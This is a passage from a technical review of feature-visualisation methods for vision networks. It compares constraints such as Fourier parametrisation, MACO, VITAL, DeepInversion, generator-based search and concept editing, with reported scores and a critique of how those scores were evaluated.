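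Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the attention layer packs too many concepts into its 768 numbers per patch, making those numbers polysemantic, while the feed-forward layer has 3,072 numbers and can keep concepts separate. They did not test this by varying the width. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) offers indirect support. In a blind comparison across three vision transformers, people found sparse autoencoder latents easier to interpret than neurons at every layer. But the comparison used real images, so it is evidence about mixed concepts and not about noise.

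Ghiasi and colleagues also removed fine detail from test photographs and found that this lowered the accuracy of ResNets much more than that of vision transformers. This does not imply that transformers will give smoother generated images, because the test only removed the small amount of fine detail that photographs contain, whereas a search can add far more.

### Depth and the frequency measurements

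Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) measured how much fine detail a search adds in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They generated ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes by maximising the logits of a vision transformer. They then used the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, to compute the average strength of each frequency in these images and in the ImageNet training photographs. The generated images had far more energy at high frequencies, even though the search was already constrained by a method from Olah and colleagues that favours low frequencies.

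Fel and colleagues did not see this excess in LeNet or VGG, two older convolutional networks. They conjecture that favouring low frequencies stops working when a network is too deep. Their own method instead fixes the strength of each frequency at its average in natural images. Depth is a plausible cause, but the older networks also differ from the transformer in architecture. Input size is less likely to explain the contrast with VGG, which normally takes 224 × 224 pixel images, as many vision transformers do. Comparing networks of the same design at several depths would separate these causes.

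The comparison by Zhu and Cangelosi has a similar limitation. Their images from ViT-B/16 were more diffuse than those from three convolutional networks, but ViT-B/16 was also the largest of the four models, with 86 million parameters compared with 4 to 26 million for the others.

The problem persists in newer networks. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) report in *VITAL* that traditional methods often produce artefacts or repeated patterns. *SALVE* (2025) still needs a smoothness penalty and random transformations to visualise sparse autoencoder latents.

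### The number of units to inspect

Large models also have more units, which makes noisy images harder to deal with, though it does not make any single image noisier. The feed-forward layers of ViT-B16 contain 36,864 units (12 × 3,072). Ghiasi and colleagues needed up to 90 seconds per image on one graphics processor, so generating one image for every unit could take 38 days. By comparison, running the model over the whole ImageNet validation set took them less than 20 minutes. With so many units, nobody can adjust the penalties by hand for each one or check every result closely for a failed search.

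## Limiting the search with the statistics of natural images

Researchers look for constraints that work without much adjustment, so that they don't have to tune penalties by hand for every unit. They can base these constraints on measurable regularities in photographs, which contain little fine detail and activate a network's channels at characteristic levels. Such constraints need no image generator, but each can remove real detail along with the noise.

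### Smoothness penalties

The mildest constraint penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row of four pixels, the sum of squared differences is 3 for noise (0, 1, 0, 1), 1 for a sharp edge (0, 0, 1, 1), and only ⅓ for a gradual ramp (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1). Penalising this sum discourages noise most, but it also favours blurred edges over sharp ones. With absolute differences instead of squares, the sum is 1 for both the edge and the ramp, which is still higher than for a blank area.

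Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. As *Feature Visualization* explains, blurring in effect penalises higher frequencies more, so edges fade along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which averages mostly over pixels of similar colour, preserves edges better.

A penalty also determines any feature of the image that the target doesn't. Zhou and colleagues point out that maximising f(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(f(x) − λR(x)). The penalty therefore acts as an assumption about which images are likely. Under a smoothness penalty alone, the most probable image is blank, although blank photographs are rare. If the target doesn't depend on the background, a plain background in the result comes from the penalty and isn't evidence about the network.

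### Random shifts and rotations

Noise often raises the target f only in one exact position. To discourage such noise, the search can apply a random transformation τ to the image x before each step, so that it maximises the average E[f(τ(x))] instead of f(x).

A unit with the weights (1, −1, 1, −1) has a response of 4 to an image with the same pattern. Shifting the image by one pixel, with the last pixel wrapping round to the front, changes the response to −4, so the average over the two positions is 0. If the weights and the image are both (1, 1, −1, −1), the response is 4 before the shift and 0 after it, so the average is 2. Random shifts thus favour broad patterns without an explicit penalty on fine ones. They affect real textures, such as the weave of a cloth, in the same way as noise, so they also suppress a texture that a unit needs in an exact position. Large rotations would also hide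 a preference for upright faces.

Olah and colleagues kept the transformations small. At each step they padded the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used rotation, scaling and cropping to visualise their concept vectors. Fel and colleagues say that deeper networks need more and stronger transformations, and that in modern architectures no number of them is enough.

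### Searching in Fourier space

Olah and colleagues searched over an image's waves, as given by the Fourier transform F, instead of its pixels. With F⁻¹ for the inverse transform, which adds the waves up again, they wrote the image as

x = F⁻¹(w · z),

where z holds the numbers that the search adjusts, one for each frequency, and w is a fixed list of scaling factors that are larger for low frequencies.

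These factors change how fast each frequency can grow. By the chain rule, the gradient for z contains a factor w, and converting back into an image multiplies the step by w again. Under plain gradient ascent, each frequency therefore grows at a rate proportional to w². If w is 1 for a broad wave and 1/10 for a wave ten times finer, the fine wave grows 100 times more slowly for the same gradient.

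The search can still reach any image, since a large enough z can produce any strength at any frequency. An edge can form if the gradient keeps pushing towards it, which is an advantage over blurring, but noise can form in the same way. Olah and colleagues weren't sure whether their method steered the search to different images or just sped it up. Results kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that the search had not finished. On the other hand, the method reduced fine noise even with all other constraints switched off.

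In practice, the method depends partly on stopping before the noise has time to grow. Fel and colleagues found that the noise still appeared in a vision transformer, so they set a fixed limit on it instead of slowing its growth.

### Fixing the strength of every frequency

Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks lie. Magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), the method of Fel and colleagues, fixes every magnitude at its average over a collection of photographs and searches only over the phases. This leaves plenty of freedom, as signals of four pixels can show:

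| Signal | Fourier transform | Magnitudes |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 0, 0, 0] | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| [0, 1, 0, 0] | 1, −i, −1, i | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| [½, ½, −½, ½] | 1, 1, −1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| [1, −1, 1, −1] | 0, 0, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 4, 0 |

The first two signals have the same magnitudes and differ only in phase, which moves the bright pixel. The third also has these magnitudes but a different shape, so phase controls more than position. If the average magnitudes were 1, 1, 1, 1, MACO could produce any of these three signals but not the fourth, which is pure fine noise.

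Writing r for the average magnitudes and φ for the phases, the search finds

φ* = arg max E[ f(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}))) ], with r = E|F(x)|,

where the first average is over random transformations and the second is over photographs. The image is then F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ*}). There is no penalty weight λ to choose, and the search has half as many numbers to adjust. MACO needs only two transformations, which are slight noise and random crops that cover a quarter of the image on average. Fel and colleagues chose to leave the phase free because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

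The constraint also excludes some real images. A close-up of regular stripes concentrates its strength in a few frequencies, like the fourth signal, so MACO can show stripes only with the usual amount of other frequencies. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing what a network relies on, including misleading cues, may require images with an unnatural spectrum. The constraint applies to the picture as a whole and doesn't limit how often a pattern occurs. The random crops may encourage repetition, because putting a copy of the object in each part of the picture helps every crop score well.

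To show which parts of an image matter, MACO adds a transparency map. The gradient for the phases is the product of two terms,

∂f/∂φ = (∂f/∂x)·(∂x/∂φ),

and the first of these already measures how strongly each pixel affects the target. Averaging it over all steps of the search gives the map at almost no extra cost. Pixels with low values become transparent, which hides areas that the search hardly used. The map is a form of attribution and leaves the search itself unchanged.

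#### How Fel and colleagues scored the images

Fel and colleagues introduced three scores and applied them to 500 class images from each of three networks. The plausibility score measures how far an image's activations lie from those of the nearest real images of the same class, so lower values are better.

The second score, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. It records each set's activations in one layer of a classifier, summarises them by their mean μ and covariance Σ, and computes

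‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For a single activation with means 3 and 1 and standard deviations 2 and 1, this gives (3 − 1)² + (2 − 1)² = 5. Lower is again better.

The transferability score is the average accuracy of six other classifiers on the generated images. An image that raises the target through noise specific to one network should score poorly. In each pair of numbers in the following table, the first is for MACO and the second is for the Fourier method of Olah and colleagues.

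| Score | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility distance | 1,473 / 1,815 | 1,097 / 1,817 | 1,248 / 1,837 |
| FID | 231 / 250 | 242 / 258 | 313 / 318 |
| Transferability | 81% / 40% | 64% / 40% | 91% / 38% |

MACO did better on every score, but its lead in FID was small (under 2% for ResNetV2). The transferability results are the most convincing because MACO doesn't use the other classifiers.

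Less natural-looking images activated the target more. When Fel and colleagues removed the crops from MACO on FlexiViT, the class logit rose from 5.1 to 8.2, and removing the noise as well raised it to 11.7. The FID worsened from 208 to 325. A high activation is therefore poor evidence that a search has succeeded, since it often means the constraints were too weak.

MACO works for directions as well as single units. The LENS Project website uses it to illustrate the main concepts behind each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a ResNet50, next to crops of real images that activate the same concepts. For "espresso", these concepts include foam, latte art and the cup's handle, and the site calls the handle a bias. An algorithm found the concepts by splitting the network's activations into recurring components, so nobody had to name them in advance.

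Results are weaker for some newer networks. Zhou and colleagues applied MACO to 100 components similar to sparse autoencoder latents in DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. The images often contained fine-grained artefacts, and human raters gave them an average of 1.92 out of 4 for clarity.

### Adding up images of different resolutions

In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) obtained recognisable pictures from CLIP without fixing the spectrum. CLIP is a pair of networks from OpenAI that converts images and texts into lists of 512 numbers, called embeddings. It was trained so that an image's embedding points in a similar direction to its caption's. Fort and Whitaker chose a description, such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", and used the cosine of the angle between its embedding and the image's as the target.

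They built the image from many versions at different resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 × 224:

x = ½ + ½ tanh( Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ) ), for resolutions r from 1 to 224.

Each Pᵣ is an image of r × r pixels, which the method enlarges to full size before adding it to the others. The tanh function keeps the brightness of every pixel between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the Pᵣ at once.

A row of four pixels shows why this helps. Suppose the row is the sum of versions with one, two and four pixels, and that enlarging a version copies its values. The gradient for a coarse pixel is then the sum of the gradients for all the fine pixels it covers. If the gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1), the finest version moves each pixel by 1 unit, the middle one by 2 and the coarsest by 4, for a total of 7. For an edge, (1, 1, −1, −1), the coarsest contribution cancels and each pixel moves by 3. For noise, (1, −1,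 1, −1), the middle and coarsest contributions both cancel and each pixel moves by only 1.

The method therefore makes fine detail develop more slowly, much as the Fourier method does. It can still produce noise, because the finest version alone can represent any image. This may be why it also needs random shifts and added noise, and possibly why a short search of 100 steps works well. Fort and Whitaker say they lack a complete theoretical explanation. In their comparison, searching over pixels gave noise, transformations and a combination of three CLIP models gave some structure, and only the full method gave a coherent picture. In the example they analyse, the energy at each frequency fell off roughly as 1/f², as it does in photographs, although the method doesn't enforce this rate.

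Fort and Whitaker conclude that models trained only to tell images apart contain much of the knowledge needed to generate them. Their reconstructions support this for CLIP. From CLIP's embedding of a picture, which compresses 150,528 numbers into 512, they recovered much of the picture's content, layout and style. Noise and recognisable pictures can have nearly the same embedding, and the constraint on the search determines which of them it finds. So when an unconstrained search returns noise, that doesn't show that CLIP has learned little about how things look.

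There is less evidence for ordinary classifiers. The main experiments all use CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, whereas a classifier with 1,000 labels only needs to retain the information that distinguishes its classes. Some CLIP models also generated poor pictures for no obvious reason, and the evidence for picture quality is mostly examples.

Fort and Whitaker also improved the pictures by subtracting the similarity to "Optical Character Recognition" from the target. Without this, the images tended to contain the description written out as text. The change makes the pictures better but less faithful to what CLIP has learned, because the written words show that text in an image can raise CLIP's score as the object itself does.

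### Matching the activations of real images

The constraints so far concern pixels, and many unnatural images satisfy them. A stronger constraint requires the image's activations throughout the network to resemble those of natural images.

DeepInversion, which Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, introduced, does this without any real images. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations during training and store a running mean and variance for each channel. These stored numbers summarise how the network responded to its training images. DeepInversion maximises a class while penalising

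Σₗ ‖μₗ(x) − μ̂ₗ‖ + Σₗ ‖σ²ₗ(x) − σ̂²ₗ‖,

where μₗ and σ²ₗ are the means and variances that a batch of generated images produces in layer l, and μ̂ₗ and σ̂²ₗ are the stored ones. It also includes a smoothness penalty and a limit on pixel values.

Yin and colleagues wanted images that could train a second network when the original data is unavailable. The second network's accuracy is a practical test of what the images contain. They generated small images from a ResNet-34 that was 95.4% accurate on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, then trained a ResNet-18 on those images alone. With images from an unconstrained search, the ResNet-18 was 13.6% accurate on real photographs, barely better than guessing. Adding penalties on the pixels raised its accuracy to 30.0%, and adding the channel statistics raised it to 91.4%.

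#### Sorting activations in VITAL

VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, matches the full distribution of activations in each channel, not just the mean and variance, to that of a set of reference images. To visualize a class, it uses 50 random training images of that class. To visualize a neuron inside the network, it uses the 50 image patches that activate the neuron most, each from a different image.

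Suppose that one channel has the activations (5, 0, 4) at three positions of the generated image and (2, 6, 1) at the same positions of a reference image. VITAL proceeds as follows:

1. It sorts the reference activations into 1, 2, 6.
2. It ranks the generated activations. The 0 is the smallest, the 4 is in the middle and the 5 is the largest.
3. It gives each generated activation the reference value of the same rank as its goal. The goals for (5, 0, 4) are therefore (6, 1, 2).
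4. It computes the mean squared difference, which is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2, and changes the image to reduce it.

The next step raises the 5 and the 0 and lowers the 4. With several reference images, VITAL sorts the values from each one separately and averages those with the same rank. It sums the losses over all channels and several layers and adds small penalties on the pixels.

Both lists in the example have a mean of 3 and a variance of 14/3, so DeepInversion's penalty for this channel would already be zero, although the distributions differ. A mean and a variance are enough to describe a bell curve, but Görgün and colleagues found that real activations often don't follow one, so they chose sorting.

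Sorting also discourages repetition. If the reference images produce a strong response in only a few positions, an image with many copies of the same eye has more high values than they do. But sorting ignores where the values occur, so the parts of an object can end up in the wrong places. Görgün and colleagues report trouble with ambulances and vacuum cleaners, and add in their conference slides that non-rigid objects in particular can lack spatial coherence.

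#### Weighting by relevance

Reference images also activate channels that don't matter to the target. For example, photographs that activate an ear detector may all contain grass, and matching every channel would reproduce the grass. For neurons inside the network, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the target before sorting. It computes relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that divides the target's value among the earlier neurons that contributed to it.

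If the reference activations are (2, 6, 1) and their relevance is (1, 0, 1), multiplying them gives (2, 0, 1). This removes the strong response of 6, which might come from grass. VITAL can also use this weighting to visualise concept vectors, by starting the propagation from the vector instead of from one neuron.

For classes, the standard version of VITAL omits relevance. Its loss doesn't use the class logit or anything computed from it, so the class affects the result only through the choice of reference images. Shuffling the final layer's weights would change what each logit responds to, but VITAL would still produce the same class images from the same references. These images show what the earlier layers detect in pictures of the class, and they may include features that don't affect the logit.

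Görgün and colleagues tried adding relevance for "agaric", a type of mushroom. The resulting image kept only the cap and the colour associated with its spores, but lost the stem. They describe the choice as a trade-off between how easily people can recognise the image and how faithful it is to the network's reasoning.

### How VITAL compares with other methods

Görgün and colleagues generated three images for each ImageNet class and scored them in three ways. Accuracy is the share of images that the network under study assigns to the intended class. FID compares the generated images with real ones. Görgün and colleagues computed it from the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, so their values aren't comparable with those of Fel and colleagues. The CLIP score is the share of images whose CLIP embedding is closer to that of the right class name than to those of the other 999. Each name's embedding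 is the average over 80 phrases containing it, like "a photo of a ...".

| Network | Images | Accuracy | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | VITAL | 99.9% | 58.8 | 66.6% |
| ResNet50 | DeepInversion | 100% | 35.8 | 29.9% |
| ResNet50 | MACO | 29.4% | 360.7 | 12.9% |
| ResNet50 | Real | – | – | 69.1% |
| ViT-L-16 | VITAL | 99.8% | 128.0 | 68.2% |
| ViT-L-16 | MACO | 44.3% | 371.5 | 3.9% |
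| ViT-L-16 | Real | – | – | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | VITAL | 89.6% | 174.3 | 56.0% |
| ViT-L-32 | MACO | 24.9% | 280.8 | 17.5% |
| ViT-L-32 | Real | – | – | 65.8% |

ViT-L-16 and ViT-L-32 are large vision transformers with patches of 16 and 32 pixels. DeepInversion has no results for them because they lack batch normalisation. The real images are ones that the network under study classified correctly.

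CLIP classified VITAL's images from ResNet50 almost as accurately as real photographs, and those from ViT-L-16 slightly more accurately. VITAL's images don't look more real than photographs, so CLIP is probably more accurate on typical examples. Real photographs include odd angles and cluttered scenes. ViT-L-32 was harder to visualize, and some classes, such as scorpion and water snake, were not clearly visible.

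DeepInversion depends heavily on generating many images together. Its CLIP score was 29.9% for batches of 64 but only 4.7% for single images, probably because one image has to reproduce statistics that describe the whole training set.

MACO's low accuracy is surprising because the method directly maximises the class logit. It is also hard to reconcile with the results of Fel and colleagues, who found that six other classifiers recognised MACO images from ResNetV2 with 82% to 97% accuracy. The two groups used different networks, image sizes and optimisers. When Görgün and colleagues increased the image size from 224 to 1,024 pixels, MACO's accuracy on ResNet50 fell from 29.4% to 2.1%. MACO therefore seems sensitive to its settings, and better settings might narrow the gap.

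VITAL takes about 40 seconds to generate a class image, including the time to process the reference images. MACO takes 23 to 28 seconds, and DeepInversion takes one to three minutes. For a neuron inside the network, VITAL takes two to three minutes.

#### The study with 58 people

Görgün and colleagues also gave 58 volunteers three tasks. In the first, participants saw a class name and rated how well generated images matched it, from 1 to 5. In the second, they rated how well images generated for a neuron inside the network matched real image patches that activate it. In both tasks, VITAL's images received roughly ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as images from the other methods, though the second task compared VITAL only with MACO.

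In the third task, participants described a generated class image without being told the class name. A language model then measured the similarity between each description and the true name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of MACO or DeepInversion. At the 5th percentile, VITAL's similarity was close to 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the others.

The third task is the most informative because nobody told the participants what to look for. The second is less informative because it tests whether VITAL's images resemble the kind of real patches that VITAL is designed to match. None of the tasks measures whether people understand the network better.

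A further study came closer to measuring this by having 42 people use the generated images to predict how covering part of a photograph would affect a unit. For neurons inside ResNet50, they were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier method. These differences are much smaller than those in the ratings, and the study covered only nine such neurons. Görgün and colleagues report no group that worked without generated images. In Fel and colleagues' pilot for a similar task, people without generated images were right 83% of the time.

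### What VITAL adds to its reference images

VITAL uses real images of the thing it is meant to show, so good scores may reflect these references more than the network. This objection applies especially to FID, because VITAL matches the activations of ResNet50's last block, and FID compares images using the averages of these activations over all positions. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that the score is aligned with their objective. A good FID also does not guarantee recognisable images. DeepInversion, which also matches activations, has an even better FID on ResNet50, but CLIP correctly classified fewer than a third of its images.

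The other scores are more independent. VITAL never uses CLIP, and it doesn't use ResNet50 to generate images from the two vision transformers. On those images, VITAL still has a much better FID than MACO, so its advantage isn't just an effect of measuring what it optimised. But any method that copies the statistics of real scorpions should produce something scorpion-like, so good CLIP and FID scores can confirm the resemblance without showing that the target responds to what the image contains.

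Görgün and colleagues address the concern about real images by varying the references for ResNet50. Using test images instead of training images lowered the CLIP score only from 66.6% to 61.6%, so the network need not have seen the references during training. With five references, the score was 57.6%. When they contaminated the references with 5, 10 or 20 images from outside the class, the scores were 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%, still well above those of the other methods. When they divided the images of a class into groups and generated one image per group, the results covered different varieties of the class.

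These experiments show that VITAL tolerates imperfect references but still depends heavily on them. ResNet50 assigned 99.9% of the images to the intended class even with 20 outsiders among the references, while CLIP's score fell by almost 20 points. With random references unrelated to the class or neuron, the images became incoherent. If the search relied mainly on what the network had learned about the class, it would not need related pictures to produce a coherent image.

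The better argument for VITAL is its relevance weighting. When all the patches contain both ears and grass, VITAL can use the network's computation to remove the grass, whereas a person looking at the patches has to guess. This benefit depends on the attribution method being right, and it doesn't apply to class images in the standard version.

Görgün and colleagues also tested 90 neurons inside ResNet50, comparing generated images with the 50 real images that activate each neuron most. The probability that a randomly chosen generated image activated the neuron more than a randomly chosen image from this top 50 was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. VITAL's images therefore activated their target neurons about as strongly as the top real images did. MACO's usually activated them less, even though MACO searches for high activation and VITAL does not.

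For polysemantic channels, VITAL first groups the top patches by similarity and then generates an image for each group. For a channel whose MACO image mixed a burrito with a dog's body, it produced a separate image of each. But the grouping already separates the two, so a person could discover them by looking at the real patches in each group. The images generated for the "pineapple" neurons show collections of fruit, which a person might also discover from real pictures, since many training pictures of pineapples show such collections.

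A direct test would show one group of people the reference images, a second group VITAL's images and a third group both, then ask all of them to predict how the neuron responds to new pictures. If the third group did no better than the first, VITAL would add little beyond a convenient summary. Neither user study included people who saw only the reference images.

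## Searching through an image generator

VITAL needs real pictures of whatever it visualises, whereas an image generator needs real pictures only during its own training. Once trained, the generator turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a new picture. A search that changes only the code can reach only pictures that the generator can produce. Concept backpropagation used a small autoencoder in this way, but a generator trained on a million or more photographs is a much stronger prior. A stronger prior also makes it harder to tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study.

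### From pixels to codes

Write G(z) for the picture that the generator draws from the code z. The search looks for

z* = arg max [ f(G(z)) − λ‖z‖² ],

where the penalty on squared length now applies to the code. One update runs as follows:

1. The generator draws x = G(z), and the network under study computes the target f(x).
2. The gradient passes back through the network to the pixels, which gives ∇f(x).
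3. The gradient continues back through the generator. Multiplying ∇f(x) by the derivative of each pixel with respect to each code number gives the gradient for the code.
4. The search subtracts the gradient of the penalty, 2λz, and takes a small step. Both networks keep their weights.

The unit f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ illustrates the third step. Suppose again that x₂ is zero in every natural image, and that the generator has learned this, so G(z) = (z, 0). At z = 1 the pixel gradient is (3, 4) and the generator's derivatives are (1, 0), so the gradient for the code is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. With λ = 0.5 the penalty subtracts 1, leaving 2, and a step of size 0.1 moves z to 1.2. A search over pixels would have raised x₂ fastest, but this search can't change x₂ because the generator sets it to zero for every code.

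Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) were the first to get nearly realistic pictures this way, in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. Their generator rebuilds photographs from the activations in the sixth layer of CaffeNet, an eight-layer classifier. They trained it to produce pictures that matched the original in both pixels and activations, and that a second network could not tell from real ones. Generators trained against such a second network are called generative adversarial networks, or GANs. During the search, the researchers limited each number in the generator's input code to a range typical of real photographs, which improved the pictures substantially.

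Codes from convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, perhaps because each number describes only a small area of the picture and nothing coordinates the areas. Codes from the sixth layer, where every number depends on the whole picture, produced coherent objects. The pictures were best when the target network was CaffeNet itself, worse for GoogLeNet, and worst for a ResNet. A poor picture of a ResNet neuron is therefore weak evidence about the ResNet, because the generator may be poorly suited to that network.

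These pictures also lacked variety. Different starting codes for "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, led to much the same close-up of a flower on a green background, which resembled the nine training photographs with the highest activation. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016), Nguyen, Clune and colleagues addressed this by adding noise and a learned prior to the update:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁∇log p(xₜ) + ε₂∇log p(c | xₜ) + noise.

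The first gradient moves the search towards more probable images, and the second moves it towards images that the classifier assigns to class c. The noise keeps the search from settling on one picture. Setting ε₁ and the noise to zero leaves the unconstrained search, which produces adversarial images.

Nobody can compute the probability p(x) of a photograph x, but the update only needs the gradient of log p(x). A network trained to remove slight noise provides an estimate, because a denoised image is a little more probable than the noisy one. If R(x) is the denoised image and σ² is the variance of the noise, ∇log p(x) is approximately (R(x) − x)/σ². This worked badly on pixels with the denoisers of 2016, so the same update was applied to codes instead.

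### Guiding a diffusion model

Diffusion models, which are denoisers trained at many levels of noise, made the idea practical for whole pictures. They start with pure noise and remove a little at each step until a picture remains. To visualise a target, we can also nudge the picture towards a higher f at each step.

Zhou and colleagues derive the combination from a requirement. Among all distributions of images whose average target reaches a given level, they want the one closest to natural images, with closeness measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The answer is

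q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(βf(x)), so that ∇log q(x) = ∇log p(x) + β∇f(x).

The strength β controls how high the average value of the target f is. Suppose 90% of natural images have f = 0, 9% have f = 1 and 1% have f = 2. With β = ln 10, the three groups get total weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 1, so their shares become 32%, 32% and 36%. Keeping only the images with f of at least 1 would give a similar average, but 90% of them would have f = 1. The weighted version contains more images with f = 2, but also some with f = 0.

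The formula applies to finished images, but most steps of the process handle noisy ones. A classifier that was not trained on such noise may return a gradient that has little to do with how it responds to ordinary images. Diffusion posterior sampling, which Zhou and colleagues adapt, avoids this by estimating the finished image at each step and computing the target there. However, early estimates are blurred averages of many possible pictures. For example, a unit might respond with 4 to both the stripes (1, −1, 1, −1) and their reverse, (−1, 1, −1, 1). If both outcomes are still possible, their average is plain grey, where the response is 0 and the gradient gives no useful guidance about stripes. A strong β at this stage can push the picture in an arbitrary direction that later steps then elaborate.

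*DiG-IN* (2023) runs the whole denoising process and measures the target on the finished picture rather than on noisy intermediate images. It then adjusts the starting noise and the text conditioning and runs the process again. The generator needs no retraining, but each update must pass a gradient back through every denoising step. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) instead visualises features inside a diffusion model itself.

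### Searching for a prompt

Many diffusion models generate images from a text prompt, so the prompt can serve as the code. In *Diffexplainer*, Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024) search for the prompt t that maximises the average of f(G(t, z)) over random starting noise z. They draw new noise at every step of the search, because a prompt fitted to one noise pattern fails with others. They use a fast version of the generator that needs fewer than ten denoising steps, which makes the gradient practical to compute. The prompt is "soft", meaning a list of numbers that need not correspond to any word.

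Some of the resulting pictures left out the object. For CaffeNet, the pictures for "bee" showed flowers, those for "flagpole" showed the US flag, and those for "dog sled" showed dogs, snow and trees without a sled. Pennisi and colleagues turned this into an automatic test by generating ten pictures for each important feature of a class and using a segmentation model to find the object. They called the feature spurious if the object filled too little of the picture. They compared the results with Salient ImageNet, in which people had labelled such features as core or spurious. Agreement exceeded 80% for animals whose features were all core or all spurious, but was about 50% for classes with both kinds. They attribute the lower agreement to the human labels, though errors in their own method could also explain it.

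One hundred students also rated how well a picture matched the part of a photograph that activated a feature. On a scale from 1 to 5, pictures from the generator search averaged 3.08, against 2.40 for a method that changes a photograph directly to increase the feature's activation. The search is still unstable, and some random seeds produce unclear pictures.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for actual words. BERT fills the blanks in a template like "a picture of a ... with ... and ...", Stable Diffusion draws the result, and the classifier scores it. BERT itself stays unchanged, but a soft prompt in front of the template steers it. An approximation called Gumbel-softmax lets the gradient pass through the choice of a word. This gradient is too weak by the time it reaches the soft prompt, so the soft prompt is also given a second, more direct goal of making BERT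 repeat the word with the best average result so far.

They scored each final prompt by drawing 100 pictures and counting how many the classifier, a robust ResNet50, assigned to the intended class. The test covered 15 classes whose five main features were all spurious and 15 whose features were all core:

| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43% | 86% |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41% | 79% |
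| Caption from DiffExplainer | 33% | 48% |
| DEXTER | 63% | 88% |

Nearly all of the gain over using the class name comes from the spurious classes, where context matters most. Removing the soft prompt's second goal lowered the average from 75% to 12%. The captions may make DiffExplainer's performance look worse than it is, because its own prompts aren't made of words.

The words can be informative by themselves. For a classifier meant to separate landbirds from waterbirds, DEXTER returned "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for one class and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for the other. The training photographs mostly showed each kind of bird in front of its own habitat. Carnemolla and colleagues used the words to sort the photographs by background and trained a new classifier on the sorted set. Its accuracy on the worst group was 90.5%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training.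 In other cases the words are not very informative. One search for the class "patio" went from "head" through "tree", "courtyard" and "terrace" to "patio", although all the main features of that class are supposed to be spurious.

Zhou and colleagues object that a text prompt is an information bottleneck. DEXTER's longer template has six blanks, and BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, so a filled template carries at most 6 × log₂(30,522), or about 89 bits, roughly as much as 11 8-bit colour values in a photograph. No prompt can specify a texture that has no name, so the search will return the nearest thing that has one.

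### Changing one concept at a time

The methods so far draw a new picture for each target. A generator can also redraw an existing photograph with more or less of a concept, which directly shows what changes. *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2025) does this without a search. A small network attached to a frozen ResNet50 computes up to 256 concept activations and uses them to classify the photograph. A second module translates the same activations into a code for StyleGAN2, a pretrained GAN. Training rewards redrawn photographs that look like the originals and get the same class.

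One way to interpret a concept is to multiply its activation by up to 4 and redraw the image. For one concept, this enlarged a cowbird's red eye. Increasing another made people squint and gave them beards, so a concept can change several things at once. Multiplying by much more than 4 gave unreliable pictures.

The attached network classified birds with 79.4% accuracy, close to the ResNet50's 80.6%. But the attached network's training selected concepts that StyleGAN2 can generate. The pictures therefore explain how the attached network classifies birds, and the ResNet50 may use other features.

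Sparse autoencoder latents need no such training. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) take the activations of a photograph's patches, move them along one latent's direction, and decode the result with a network trained to turn such activations into images. For one latent, the real examples suggested pale tail feathers, but also birds in flight or a particular pose, whereas raising the latent simply turned the tail white.

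They also tried latents that describe the whole photograph. Following the gradient of such a latent directly soon ruined the picture, much as an unconstrained search does. Moving along a combination of already active patch latents changed the picture gradually, for example by turning a brown neck grey with black spots.

To measure how much the altered pictures help, Gu and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Terra which of two unseen photographs activates a latent more. For bird photographs and DINOv3, it was right 66.3% of the time when it saw only photographs with high activations. Adding photographs with low activations raised this to 73.0%, and then adding the altered pictures raised it to 74.8%. The altered pictures helped in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and model, but never by more than 1.8 points. Ordinary photographs with low activations, which are very easy to find, raised accuracy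 by as much as 6.9 points.

Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, found that generated pictures can even do harm. They trained a diffusion model to draw pairs of images that differ in one concept, and GPT-4.1 described the concept from them. They then tested whether the description predicted which unseen real images activate the concept. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, and 50% corresponds to guessing:

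| Images shown | Synthetic faces | Tissue samples | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| High activations only | 62.0% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
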